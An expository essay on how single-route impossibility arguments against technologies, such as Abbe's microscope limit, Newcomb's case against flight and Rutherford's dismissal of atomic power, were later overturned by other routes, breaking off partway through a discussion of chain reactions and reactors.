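# How often single-route impossibility arguments against technologies proved wrong

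## What a single-route impossibility argument claims

A single-route impossibility argument claims that a technology cannot exist because one way of building it must fail. Scientists and engineers have argued this way against aircraft, atomic power and moon rockets. Some now argue the same way that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can never reach certain human abilities. Several of the most famous wrong predictions in the history of technology have this form. Other impossibility claims have held up, though people seldom retell them.

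The form has three lines. Call the capability in dispute the goal, G, and describe it without saying how anybody would achieve it. Call one particular way of trying to reach it a route, R. Then:

1. Route R cannot reach goal G.
2. There is no route to G except R.
3. So G is impossible.

The first line rests on a route limit, which is a demonstrated reason, usually a calculation, why R falls short. The second line is the closure premise. Authors tend to write mostly about the route limit and often leave the closure premise unstated, so readers have to supply it themselves for the conclusion to follow.

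If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true, so when someone later reaches G, at least one premise was false. The author may have miscalculated the limit, and R worked after all, or the limit may have been correct and someone reached G by another route. A colleague can catch an error in the limit by redoing the calculation, but this will never expose a false closure premise, because that error isn't in the calculation.

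How much a single-route impossibility proof establishes depends on how the goal is worded. If the goal is to distinguish two neighbouring molecules with a lens and visible light, a proof that lenses and visible light cannot do this shows that the goal is impossible. The same proof establishes much less if the goal is to detect a single molecule, because that goal doesn't specify a method.

### The diffraction limit

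The molecule example comes from *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article that the American astronomer Simon Newcomb published in September 1901. The article is mostly about flight but opens with the limits of human knowledge. Newcomb wrote that the power of the microscope has a "limit set by the very nature of ...". He added that molecules lie far below that limit, and that a single one is so minute that its existence "could never be made known to us by any process whatever".

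The physics behind the limit was sound, and by then it was nearly thirty years old. Ernst Abbe, who worked on microscopes for the Zeiss workshop in Jena, published the theory in 1873. His 56-page paper contains no formulas in mathematical notation, so the clearest early derivation for a general audience may be Hugo Krüss's 1879 lecture, *Ueber die Grenze der Leistungsfähigkeit der Mikroskope* (on the limit of what microscopes can do).

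Take the object to be a grating, a row of fine parallel lines a distance *d* apart. Light passing through it fans out into several beams, one going straight on and others leaving to the sides. The first side beam leaves at an angle α for which sin α = λ/*d*, where λ is the wavelength, so finer lines throw it out wider. A lens that catches only the straight beam receives light but no trace of the lines. Krüss described a way to check this with a silverfish scale under the microscope: block the side beams, and the fine stripes vanish from the image while the coarse outline stays. To show the lines, then, the lens has to catch the first side beam as well. Lighting the object from a steep angle helps by a factor of two, because the straight beam can then enter at one edge of the lens and the side beam at the other. Putting a liquid of refractive index *n* between object and lens helps by a factor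 of *n*. The finest spacing the microscope can show is therefore

*d* = λ / (2*n* sin α) = λ / (2NA)

where α is now half the angle of the cone of light that the lens accepts, and NA, the numerical aperture, is short for *n* sin α. For green light of 550 nanometres (nm) and a very good oil-immersion lens with an NA of 1.4, *d* comes to 550/2.8, or about 200 nm. A small molecule measures roughly 1 nm. Better grinding of the lens cannot close a gap of that size, since sin α never exceeds 1 and the usual immersion oils have an *n* of about 1.5.

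Nobody has found an error in Abbe's argument. When three chemists and physicists won the 2014 Nobel Prize for getting past the 200 nm mark, Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors developers of superresolution microscopy* reported that Abbe's limit "still holds". Newcomb's "any process whatever" was wrong, because several processes can get past that mark, and each avoids something Abbe took for granted.

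Electron microscopes use electrons instead of visible light. The same formula applies, but the wavelength of a fast electron is thousands of times shorter, so the smallest visible detail shrinks to around a tenth of a nanometre. According to *Recognizing the diffraction limit*, a history of the subject, Abbe had already taken a small step in this direction by pointing out that photographic plates respond to shorter wavelengths than the eye does. He estimated the gain at three to two. The specimen in an electron microscope has to be thin and sit in a vacuum, which makes living cells very hard to study.

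Scanning probe microscopes, which date from the 1980s, use no lens, and most use no light. They move a fine tip across a surface and build up an image point by point from the interaction between the two. Near-field optical microscopes still use light, but they shine it through a hole much narrower than a wavelength, held almost against the specimen. The physicist Eric Betzig imaged single molecules with one in 1993. All these instruments can image only surfaces.

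Super-resolution fluorescence is the most surprising of the lot, because it keeps the visible light, the lens and the distance. What it gives up is the assumption that everything inside one blurred spot shines at once. Fluorescent molecules absorb light of one colour and give out another, and experimenters have learned to switch them on and off. In stimulated emission depletion, which Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed in 1994 and Hell's group demonstrated in 2000, one laser beam excites the molecules in a spot of the usual width. A second beam, dark at its centre and bright all round, forces the outer molecules back down before they can fluoresce. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2014* (2014) gives the width of the region that still glows as

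*d* = λ / (2NA √(1 + *I*/*I*ₛ))

where *I* is the peak strength of the second beam and *I*ₛ is a constant of the dye, the strength at which the switching-off begins to saturate. With *I* at 99 times *I*ₛ the square root is 10, and 200 nm becomes 20 nm. Abbe's expression is still there in the formula, with a new factor beside it that has no upper bound. In practice the bound is the damage that such strong light does to tissue.

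Betzig's later method, photoactivated localisation microscopy (2006), images a few molecules at a time. A weak flash switches on molecules at random, so few that each blurred spot comes from only one. The spot is still just as wide, but an observer who knows it has a single source can estimate its centre, and with *N* photons the error shrinks by a factor of √*N*. A hundred photons reduce the error from 200 nm to 20 nm. The experimenter then bleaches those molecules, switches on the next few, and repeats the process until the positions form a picture.

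Newcomb's sentence had already proved false in 1989, without a sharper image. That year W. E. Moerner and Lothar Kador detected single molecules of the dye pentacene, in a crystal cooled to 4 degrees above absolute zero, from the light each one absorbed. Abbe's limit restricts how close two objects can be and still be told apart, so it doesn't rule out detecting a single molecule that can be picked out by its colour.

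Abbe had been more careful than Newcomb, at least at first. In his 1873 paper, he said the limit held as long as nobody brought in conditions "completely beyond the theory stated here" (Birk's translation, in *Super-Resolution Microscopy*, 2017), which is close to declining to claim that no other route existed. In 1880 he even named a gap. His theory covered objects that diffract light from elsewhere, and he thought self-luminous objects escaped it, though this would make no difference to microscopy until somebody found "microscopic fireflies". Fluorescent molecules roughly fit that description, but he was wrong about the gap, because diffraction also blurs the image of a glowing object, a case covered by Lord Rayleigh's 1896 analysis. Getting past the limit also required switching the molecules on and off.

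In between, Abbe sounded much more categorical. In an 1878 report on an exhibition of scientific instruments, Abbe, Kronecker and colleagues' *Bericht über die wissenschaftlichen Apparate auf der Londoner internationalen Ausstellung*, he ended his chapter by predicting that lenses would steadily improve. He added that efforts based on a fundamentally different idea of the task would fail against barriers that the nature of things sets against human illusions. This comes near to a closure premise, although he was writing about building microscopes and did not extend the claim to every conceivable process. The stronger version stuck, and by Birk's account microscopists generally treated 200 nm as the absolute limit of light microscopy at a distance for about a century.

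### Four claims that are easily confused with it

Perpetual motion is impossible for a different reason, which can be called a law-based impossibility. Conservation of energy applies to every machine, including those nobody has thought of, so the argument needs no separate premise about other routes. Anyone who rejects the argument has to dispute the law itself. Newcomb's phrase about the nature of light makes the microscope's limit sound like a law-based impossibility too. The limit does follow from a law, but that law is about waves passing through a lens, and the goal was to learn about a molecule. A useful check is to ask whether the law covers every way of reaching the goal or only the one the author had in mind.

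A claim that something will not happen for fifty years is a forecast about speed. The science writer Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), quotes an example from Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research. In December 1945 Bush told a Senate committee that a rocket able to carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and hit a chosen city was "impossible for many years". He put a time limit on the impossibility, and his statement did not assume any particular route to building the rocket.

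Bush also said that he did not think anyone in the world "knows how to do such a thing". That claim is only about the state of knowledge, and it can be true the day before somebody finds out how. People do draw strong conclusions from weak claims like these two, though. Bush went on to tell the senators that "we can leave that out of our thinking", which is advice people normally give about something that cannot happen.

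The fourth neighbour is the barrier result, a theorem that a stated method cannot do better than a stated bound. Mathematics has many of these, and a careful author draws no conclusion from them about other methods. In his article, Newcomb reminds readers that mathematicians struggled for thousands of years to square the circle, trisect the angle and double the cube, and then proved that all three were impossible. They proved only that nobody can do these things with a compass and an unmarked ruler. Trisecting an angle is easy with two marks on the ruler, as Greek geometers already knew. The theorem is correct, but Newcomb leaves out the tools, which makes a result about one method read like a result about the goal.

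### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

The best-known attempt to sort such mistakes is Clarke's, which divides them into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but cannot see that they point to an inescapable conclusion. Clarke put Newcomb's verdict on flight in this group, arguing that the means were already available. In a failure of imagination, which Clarke calls "less blameworthy, and more interesting", the expert handles the available facts correctly, but the vital ones are still undiscovered and he does not admit that they might exist. Clarke's example is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 of the heavenly bodies that "we can never know anything of their chemical or mineralogical structure". The spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements from the light they give out or absorb, proved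 Comte wrong within decades.

Clarke's failure of nerve corresponds only roughly to the bad sum, and his failure of imagination only roughly to false closure. Clarke sorted by what the expert could have known at the time, and a closure premise can be false in either of his ways, because the other route may be undiscovered or may already be in print where the expert has not read it. Newcomb's sentence about molecules is a failure of imagination, since in 1901 nobody knew that electrons have a wavelength, and there were no lasers. Clarke says that Comte cannot be blamed for not imagining the spectroscope, which seems right, and the same goes for Newcomb and the electron microscope. Both men can still be blamed for writing "never", because they had no evidence about instruments that did not yet exist.

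Clarke also drew from his cases the law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong". He meant it partly as a joke, explaining that in physics "elderly" means over thirty. His cases are weak evidence of how often such scientists are wrong, because he picked cases in which they had been.

### What to ask of each case

Anecdotes of this kind become comparable only if one puts the same questions to all of them.

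- **Who said what, and how strongly?** Abbe in 1873 and Newcomb in 1901 relied on the same limit, and only one of them wrote "any process whatever". Later retellings often sharpen a hedged remark, so the original wording matters.
- **Which limit had somebody actually shown?** It may be a theorem, a calculation from measured values or a run of failed attempts, and it may concern a slightly different goal from the one in the conclusion, as the limit on telling neighbours apart did.
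- **Did the author argue for closure or assume it?** Newcomb assumed it. An author who lists the alternatives and gives a reason against each has made a better argument, even if the list later proves too short.
- **What happened?** An argument counts as overturned if somebody later reached the goal. It counts as upheld if somebody has ruled the goal out altogether, or if serious attempts have gone on failing.
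- **How long did it take?** Moerner and Kador's detection came 88 years after Newcomb's article, and electron microscopes had shown large single molecules well before that. From Abbe's paper to the first working depletion microscope it was 127 years. Delays like these leave "never" just as wrong, but they change what the mistake cost. A laboratory that took Newcomb at his word in 1901 and spent its money on better lenses would have lost nothing by it for decades.

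## Arguments from scale: heavier-than-air flight

Insects fly easily, large birds fly with effort, and no living animal as heavy as a grown person flies at all. Shortly before the first aeroplanes, two eminent American scientists treated this pattern as evidence about machines. Joseph LeConte, a geologist at the University of California, concluded that a flying machine was physically impossible, but later retracted the claim. Simon Newcomb, in the same article in which he dismissed the single molecule, attached a condition to his verdict that most retellings omit.

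### LeConte's fifty pounds

LeConte published his argument in November 1888 as *The Problem of a Flying-Machine*, in Popular Science Monthly. He rested it on three facts that he called indisputable:

1. No animal much heavier than 50 pounds can fly. Natural selection has pushed against this ceiling and failed to pass it.
2. An animal is a far more effective machine than any that people can hope to build, so an artificial flyer cannot exceed 50 pounds either.
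3. A flying machine with its fuel and its engineer cannot weigh less than 300 or 400 pounds.

Part of the trouble, as he saw it, was the steersman. A bird's brain weighs perhaps an ounce and a human engineer 150 pounds.

He was right about the weight of the machine. The Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer weighed 605 pounds without a pilot. His ceiling also fits living birds fairly well, since the heaviest bustards reach about 40 pounds. But some extinct animals far exceeded it, even though they had to feed, breed and get off the ground using only their own muscles. Estimates for the largest pterosaurs, flying reptiles from the age of the dinosaurs, reach 400 pounds or more.

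The claim about muscle is the weakest of the three. The nineteenth-century *Scientific American* article *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* described a steam engine that weighed 13 pounds with its boiler and produced over one horsepower. A trained 160-pound cyclist can produce slightly less than that for about a minute. The engine also needs fuel and water, but without them it weighs about a twelfth as much as the cyclist.

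LeConte withdrew the words "physically impossible" in April 1894, in *New Lights on the Problem of Flying*, published in the same magazine. He changed his mind because of how a flat surface behaves when it moves fast and lies nearly level.

Air presses on such a plane at right angles to its surface. If the front edge tilts up by a small angle α, nearly all the force holds the plane up, and the drag is only the weight times tan α. The force also grows with the square of the speed and, at small angles, in proportion to the tilt. So a plane that flies twice as fast can carry the same load at a quarter of the tilt, with a quarter of the drag. Power is drag times speed, so the power needed halves. For LeConte's own figure of 400 pounds and a tilt of two degrees, the drag is 14 pounds, and at 60 feet per second the engine has to deliver about 1.5 horsepower.

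Real wings do worse than this calculation predicts, because friction grows with speed and eventually cancels the saving in power. Still, Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had found by experiment that one horsepower could hold up as much as 200 pounds. The calculation doesn't depend on muscle or feathers, so a limit on the weight of birds doesn't affect it.

### Newcomb's squares and cubes

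Newcomb's argument was more general. If two flying machines have the same design but one is twice as long in every dimension, the larger has 2³ = 8 times the volume, and therefore 8 times the weight, but only 2² = 4 times the wing area. Each square foot of its wing has to hold up twice as much weight. From this square-cube law, Newcomb inferred that the first successful machine would be the smallest possible one, built by a watchmaker and able to "carry nothing heavier than an insect".

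He concluded that a vehicle that could carry even one man from place to place "requires the discovery of some new metal or some new force". He had opened the subject by declining to answer yes or no, because he knew people would remind him of other philosophers who had called things impossible too soon.

Newcomb wrote about flight again in the *Independent*, a weekly, on 22 October 1903, two weeks after Langley's man-carrying machine had dropped into the Potomac. An expanded version is the last chapter of his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). In it he imagines an inventor whose machine fits in a watch-case and can fly round the room carrying a button. The inventor then doubles every dimension. The new machine weighs eight times as much, but its wings can support only four times the original total weight, so it can carry only two or three buttons. By Newcomb's reasoning,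 after enough further doublings the machine would fall to the floor.

The wings can support only four times the old total if both machines fly at the same speed. Newcomb doesn't say so, but the sum needs it, as the lift equation shows:

*L* = ½ρ*v*²*SC*

Here *L* is the lift, ρ the density of the air, *v* the speed through it and *S* the wing area. *C*, the lift coefficient, depends on the shape of the wing and its angle to the air. In level flight the lift equals the weight *W*, so the speed that a machine needs is

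*v* = √(2*W* / ρ*SC*)

Only the ratio of weight to wing area matters. Doubling every length doubles this ratio, which raises the speed by a factor of √2.

| Quantity | Factor when every length doubles |
|---|---|
| Weight | 8 |
| Wing area | 4 |
| Weight per unit of wing area | 2 |
| Speed needed to stay up | √2, about 1.4 |
| Power needed | 8√2, about 11.3 |
| Power needed per pound of machine | √2, about 1.4 |

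The larger machine can therefore fly if it goes 41 per cent faster. But its engine has to give 1.4 times as much power for each pound of machine, and Newcomb reckoned, plausibly, that doubling an engine's dimensions gives less than eight times the power. Stress in the frame also doubles. For any given engine and material, a design will not fly beyond a certain size, but the law doesn't determine that size, and Newcomb never calculated it.

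He knew that his argument left out speed. In the same essay he explains that a flat surface at any slight tilt can, at some speed, "bear any required weight", and that one ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second. He did not think this made the flying machine practical, because he could not see how anything moving so fast would land.

Newcomb also knew how narrow his law was. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a builder could escape it by combining many small machines instead of enlarging one. Newcomb replied that this was "quite true" and that his law covered only machines "on the same model throughout". His only remaining objection was to ask how anyone would apply the combined forces, which left the closure premise undemonstrated.

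His survey of engines was also incomplete. He covered steam and electricity but not petrol, although the machine that had just fallen into the Potomac had a petrol engine that produced about 52 horsepower and weighed some 200 pounds.

Newcomb's wording became more certain over time. In the 1903 article he compares flight with squaring the circle, then adds "I do not claim that this is a necessary conclusion", according to the text in Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*. The 1906 chapter, which his preface describes as mainly the Independent article with parts of the 1901 one, omits that sentence. It calls the case against flight by any combination of known materials, machinery and forces "as complete as it is possible for the demonstration of any physical fact". By the time the book came out, the Wrights had been flying for more than two years, though few people had seen them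 and many doubted the reports.

### The Wright Flyer in numbers

*The Achievement of Flight*, a history of NASA's work in aerodynamics, opens with the telegram Orville Wright sent home on 17 December 1903. In it he reported four flights against a 21-mile-an-hour wind, at an average speed of 31 miles an hour through the air. With Wilbur aboard, the Flyer weighed about 745 pounds (338 kilograms, or 3,315 newtons). Its two wings had a total area of 510 square feet (47.4 square metres), and its engine produced about 12 horsepower.

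Each square foot of wing therefore carried 1.5 pounds. At 31 miles an hour, or 13.9 metres per second, in cold air with a density of 1.29 kilograms per cubic metre, the lift equation gives

*C* = 3,315 / (½ × 1.29 × 13.9² × 47.4) ≈ 0.56

A gently curved wing reaches that figure at an angle of a few degrees and can reach nearly twice that before it stalls. So the Flyer could produce more lift than it needed at 45 feet per second, well below Newcomb's few hundred. It had about five times the area of his ten-foot plane, and its wings were curved. *Chanute Experiments*, an account by the American engineer Octave Chanute, reports that the German glider pilot Lilienthal had found that curved wings gave three to seven times the support of flat ones at very small angles.

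Power was a tighter constraint. If two-thirds of the engine's output got through the chains and propellers, about 8 horsepower, or 6,000 watts, did useful work. Dividing that by the speed gives a thrust of roughly 430 newtons, so the drag could not exceed about an eighth of the weight. The Flyer stayed within this limit with little to spare, helped by flying within a few feet of the ground, where a wing's drag is lower. Each useful horsepower carried about 93 pounds, which was enough to fly even though it was less than half of Langley's best figure.

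The engine weighed about 180 pounds, or 15 pounds per horsepower, while Langley's weighed 4 pounds per horsepower. According to the table, power per pound has to rise with the square root of length, so an engine with nearly four times the power per pound would suit a machine up to fourteen times as long, though the frame would have broken at a far shorter length.

### Stiffness without a new metal

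Newcomb specified that a sheet of the new metal 20 metres square and a millimetre thick should be "as stiff as a board" and weigh no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size has a volume of 0.4 cubic metres and would weigh about 1.1 tons, so it very nearly meets the weight limit. It would not be stiff enough, and neither would any other metal, because a sheet's bending stiffness is proportional to the cube of its thickness, and a millimetre is too thin.

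The Wrights made their wings stiff by making the structure deep. They set one wing about six feet above the other, joined them with upright wooden struts, and ran steel wires diagonally across the openings. When lift bends this structure upwards, the upper wing is compressed and the lower one is put in tension. The struts and wires keep the wings from sliding past each other, so the frame behaves like a single beam six feet deep. Railway engineers had built bridges on the same principle for decades, and Chanute, a railway engineer himself, had applied it to a glider in 1896.

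Splitting Newcomb's sheet, of thickness *t*, into two sheets half as thick and holding them a distance *h* apart raises the bending stiffness, in the ideal case, by a factor of 3(*h*/*t*)². With *t* at 1 millimetre and *h* at 1.8 metres, the same weight of metal becomes nearly ten million times as stiff. The struts and wires add some weight and a good deal of drag, but spruce, muslin and steel wire turned out to be enough for flight.

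Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) asked what Newcomb, who had died two years before, would have said of a young man crossing half a continent in a machine that "did not involve the discovery of new forces or material".

### How to stop

Newcomb asked of the airman in the Independent, "How is he ever going to stop?" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024). He reasoned that speed alone holds the machine up, so it begins to fall if it slows down, and tilting the wings further to compensate increases the resistance. In 1901 he had made a similar point about breakdowns, arguing that a steamship with a dead engine floats until help comes, but a flying machine would drop "like a wounded bird".

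The wings hold the machine up as long as air flows over them, but both worries treat the engine as doing this. When the engine stops, the pilot lowers the nose a little, and the machine's weight pulls it forward down a gentle slope. If lift is seven times drag, it travels seven feet for every foot of height it loses. Just above the ground the pilot raises the nose, which increases the lift coefficient, so the wings can carry the weight at a lower speed. Newcomb had described this manoeuvre and counted the added drag against it, but the drag helps the pilot land by slowing the machine until it touches down.

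People had been doing this for years. Chanute counted more than 2,000 successful glides by Lilienthal between 1891 and 1896, the longest about 1,200 feet. Lilienthal then died in a fall from a machine that Chanute thought was in bad order. The Wrights made several hundred more glides in the autumn of 1902. Wind also helped. The Flyer moved through the air at 31 miles an hour against a 21-mile-an-hour wind, so it crossed the sand at 10, about the pace of a runner.

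### What engineers thought at the time

Scientific American's *Myths about the Wright Brothers* rejects the popular story that everyone thought flight was impossible until the Wrights flew. Langley was spending 50,000 dollars from the War Department on his machine. Bell was building kites out of many small cells, and Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, had tested a giant steam-driven machine that lifted off its rails. In the same month as Newcomb's first article, Wilbur Wright told a society of engineers in Chicago that the difficulties fell into three classes: wings, power, and balance and steering. He said the first two were already solved to a certain extent, in a passage quoted in *The Wright Brothers*, a chapter in a history of aeronautics. That left balance and steering, which Newcomb barely discussed.

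Two quotations have done much to keep the story in circulation. One, attributed to Newcomb, calls flight by machines heavier than air "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible". Today in Science History lists it as widely quoted, but always without a source.

The other comes from a New York Times editorial of 9 October 1903, which predicted that a working flying machine might take from one million to ten million years. The editorial was making fun of Langley's failure two days earlier. The writer guessed how long a bird might need to evolve wings and multiplied the guess for comic effect. The figure didn't come from a serious calculation, although the editorial did add a proviso about the strength and weight of materials, which is a brief version of Newcomb's point.

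Some people who believed in heavier-than-air flight also relied on the square-cube law. Writing in Popular Science Monthly in 1904, just after the first flights, Chanute expected flying machines to be fast and useful for sport, but he used the law to argue that they would have to stay small and carry few passengers. A Boeing 747 weighs up to 875,000 pounds on 5,650 square feet of wing, or 155 pounds per square foot, about a hundred times the Flyer's load. At the Flyer's lift coefficient, it would therefore have to go ten times as fast to take off, about 310 miles an hour. Flaps that roughly triple the coefficient reduce that speed to about 180. The law still applies to the 747, but builders have made such large aircraft possible with higher speeds, long runways and better engines.

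### A helicopter driven by pedals

Newcomb thought that if any flying machine could work, it would be one with wings that spun around a vertical axis. Helicopters work this way, and a century later they prompted another argument from weight and power. In 1980 the American Helicopter Society offered a prize for a helicopter powered only by human muscle. Under the rules in the Vertical Flight Society's *Human Powered Helicopter*, it had to hover for a minute in a single flight, reach a height of 3 metres at some point during that flight, and stay within a small marked square throughout.

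Progress was poor. The society's director, Mike Hirschberg, wrote in RotorHub (2013) that dozens of machines had appeared over 33 years. The best flight of the 1980s got 8 inches off the ground for 6.8 seconds, and a Japanese team managed 19.4 seconds in 1994. Several studies concluded that nobody could win because, even on the most optimistic assumptions, a person could not produce enough power to meet every requirement in one flight. In *The human-powered helicopter* (2002), Filippone found that a team might reach either the height or the duration, "but not both, due to insufficient power". In 2007 he wrote that the requirements could not realistically be met.

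The physics behind these studies is simple in outline. A rotor stays up by pushing air down, and it costs less energy to push a lot of air slowly than a little air fast. The least power that can hold up a weight *W*, well away from the ground, is

*P* = *W*^(3/2) / √(2ρ*A*)

where *A* is the area that the rotors sweep. For a fixed weight, doubling the diameter of the rotors halves the power. Close to the ground the requirement falls further, because the ground slows the air that the rotor pushes down. This ground effect fades as the height approaches the radius of the rotor.

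On 13 June 2013 Todd Reichert, a Canadian engineer and competitive speed skater, flew a pedal-powered helicopter called Atlas for 64 seconds and met all the conditions. AeroVelo, the company he founded with Cameron Robertson, says in *Atlas technical info* that the machine had four rotors, each with a radius of 10.2 metres, and measured 46.4 metres across at its widest. Scientific American's *Giant Human-Powered Helicopter Flies as Young Engineers Meet “Impossible” Challenge* gives its weight as 121 pounds and Reichert's as 160. He produced 1,100 watts for the first 12 seconds and averaged 690 over the flight.

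With those figures, the formula gives a minimum of about 790 watts for hovering away from the ground, before any losses to friction. Reichert's average power was lower than that. Atlas could stay up because its height of 3 metres was less than a third of its rotors' radius, close enough for ground effect to reduce the power it needed. Its flight therefore did not refute Filippone's claim that human-powered hovering outside ground effect was impossible.

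An assumption about size proved wrong. Human-powered helicopters are too fragile for the slightest gust and have to fly indoors, and Reichert and Robertson thought that earlier teams had kept their rotors small to fit into gymnasiums. They looked for a larger space and found a barn, then an indoor football centre. Large rotors are worth having only if they stay light, so the two wrote software that optimised the aerodynamics and the structure together. *Design and development of the ATLAS human-powered helicopter* describes the method. Most of their materials had been around for decades. They also replaced a clever control system with one that the pilot worked by leaning, which cut the weight by a tenth and, together with a reduction in drag, cut the power needed by a fifth.

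Newcomb's opponents had got round his limit with a different design, but Atlas won by the route the studies had examined. The limit itself was therefore wrong, because the studies had overestimated the minimum power a pedalled rotor needs. Reichert and Robertson learned of Filippone's 2007 paper only after they had won. Their rotors were also a compromise. The builders told Machine Design, for its article *Inside the Sikorsky Prize Winning Human Powered Helicopter*, that they had stopped at the largest size they could comfortably build, and that the ideal machine would be 30 per cent bigger.

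## Arguments from energy: atomic power and rockets

No machine can give out more energy than goes into it, so an energy budget seems a sound basis for calling something impossible. In 1926 the chemist A. W. Bickerton used a correctly calculated one to rule out sending anything to the Moon. Seven years later Ernest Rutherford, whom Bickerton had taught in New Zealand, used another, also correctly calculated, to dismiss the prospect of atomic power.

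### What Rutherford said

Rutherford, head of the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, was the world's leading nuclear physicist. At the British Association's meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, he reviewed a quarter of a century's work on turning one element into another. Nature's report five days later, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), records a warning to people who hoped to get power this way: "such expectations are the merest moonshine".

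That sentence is a reporter's paraphrase, and other versions differ from it in strength. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a milder one, in which he dismisses as moonshine the use of atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". In a Canadian newspaper's version, reprinted in the quotation collection *Ernest Rutherford*, he calls bombardment "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". The strongest version, in his 1939 biography, says he believed scientists were not likely ever to control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent. Depending on whose notes one trusts, his remark was about the state of knowledge, one route, or every route. Some of the notes were poor. The Otago Daily Times' *Beliefs Shattered* (1933) described him splitting the atom into "at least 80 constituents", probably a muddled reference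 to the eighty-odd chemical elements he had mentioned.

He had been thinking about the prospect for thirty years. In 1904 he wrote that controlling the rate of radioactive decay would yield an enormous amount of energy from a little matter. By 1914 he thought this unpromising, because every attempt to change the rate had failed. In a letter to the chemist Arthur Smithells, which Badash and colleagues also quote, he came close to arguing that no route existed. If atomic disintegration were feasible, he wrote, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". He was trying to calm fears that the Earth might blow up, and the argument is fair for that purpose. It fails against reactors, because a uranium deposit at Oklo in Gabon ran as a natural reactor about two billion years ago.

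### The budget for a beam of protons

Most of the experiments discussed at Leicester were by John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in Rutherford's laboratory. They accelerated protons, the positively charged nuclei of hydrogen, and fired them at lithium. When a proton entered a lithium nucleus, the nucleus split into two helium nuclei that flew apart with great energy.

A proton accelerated through half a million volts carries 0.5 million electronvolts (MeV), and each split releases about 17 MeV, or 34 times as much. One proton in 34 would have to hit for the energy released to match the energy supplied. In practice, fewer than one in ten million did. Ten million protons carry 5 million MeV, so even one hit among them would release only about three millionths of the energy supplied, before counting losses in the machine.

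Rutherford's verdict on this route is still correct, because a better accelerator would not have made it work. Nuclei occupy a tiny part of the space in solid matter, and they repel protons because both carry positive charge. A proton loses its energy to the electrons it knocks loose and stops within a few hundredths of a millimetre. Raising the voltage helps it overcome the repulsion but increases the energy lost with every miss. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) compares the method to making antimatter in a particle accelerator and burning it in an engine.

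### Szilard's neutrons

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. It annoyed him, and while crossing Southampton Row he thought of a way round its argument. According to the BBC's *A Point of View*, he dated the idea to 12 September in one account and early October in another.

His route used neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered at the Cavendish the year before. A neutron has no charge, so nuclei don't repel it and electrons hardly slow it. In a large enough block of material, nearly every neutron ends up in a nucleus. Rutherford knew this. Nature's account of the discussion predicts that the neutron will prove "a very powerful weapon of research". But physicists made neutrons by bombarding elements such as beryllium with charged particles, and most of those particles missed the nuclei, so energy was still wasted,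 but at an earlier stage.

Szilard saw that the reaction might supply its own neutrons. If the nucleus of some element split when it absorbed one neutron, and released two, those two could split two more nuclei, and so on. About thirty years earlier, the chemist Frederick Soddy had said that the difference between radium and an explosive was that the break-up of one radium atom did not set off another.

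Physicists describe such a chain with the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. Some neutrons escape and others enter nuclei that don't split, so *k* is always lower than the number released per split. Start with 1,000 neutrons:

- If *k* is 0.9, the next generations have 900, 810 and 729, and after a hundred generations none are left.
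- If *k* is exactly 1, the number stays at 1,000 and the material gives off steady power.
- If *k* is 1.1, the next generations have 1,100, 1,210 and 1,331, and the hundredth has nearly 14 million.

When *k* is below 1, each starting neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, including itself, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9. When *k* is 1 or above, the total keeps growing until the fuel runs down. Rutherford compared the energy spent on each projectile with the energy released from at most one nucleus. In a chain reaction, the first neutron can lead to the release of energy from any number of nuclei while the fuel lasts, so the energy spent making that neutron hardly matters.

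Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He suspected beryllium, partly because a published value for the mass of helium was wrong. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He also wanted to test all 92 elements, including uranium, which he thought would cost about £2,000, but he could interest few physicists in the idea.

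### Fission and the first reactor

At the end of 1938, the year after Rutherford died, chemists in Berlin discovered that a uranium nucleus can split in two when a neutron strikes it. Within weeks physicists had established that each fission also releases two or three neutrons.

Enrico Fermi, who had just moved from Rome to Columbia University in New York, was skeptical at first. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, retells how the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him about the chance of a chain reaction and he answered "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him to explain, Fermi said he meant a remote possibility, and when pressed again, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote. Fermi was too pessimistic, but he had given a probability that he could revise, and he began measuring almost at once.

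The doubt was reasonable, because only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, which splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb fast neutrons without splitting. *Piles of piles* (Reed 2020) explains how slowing the neutrons solves this problem. A neutron leaves a fission at about 20 million metres per second. Once slowed to a couple of thousand metres per second, it is over 200 times as likely to split a uranium-235 nucleus it meets as to be absorbed by a uranium-238 nucleus it meets. Even in natural uranium, fission is then more likely than absorption by uranium-238, by about 1.4 to 1 (200 times 0.7 per cent). The neutrons can be slowed by spreading lumps of uranium through a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. Ordinary water absorbs too many, but heavy water, which contains the heavier isotope of hydrogen,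 works, and so does very pure graphite.

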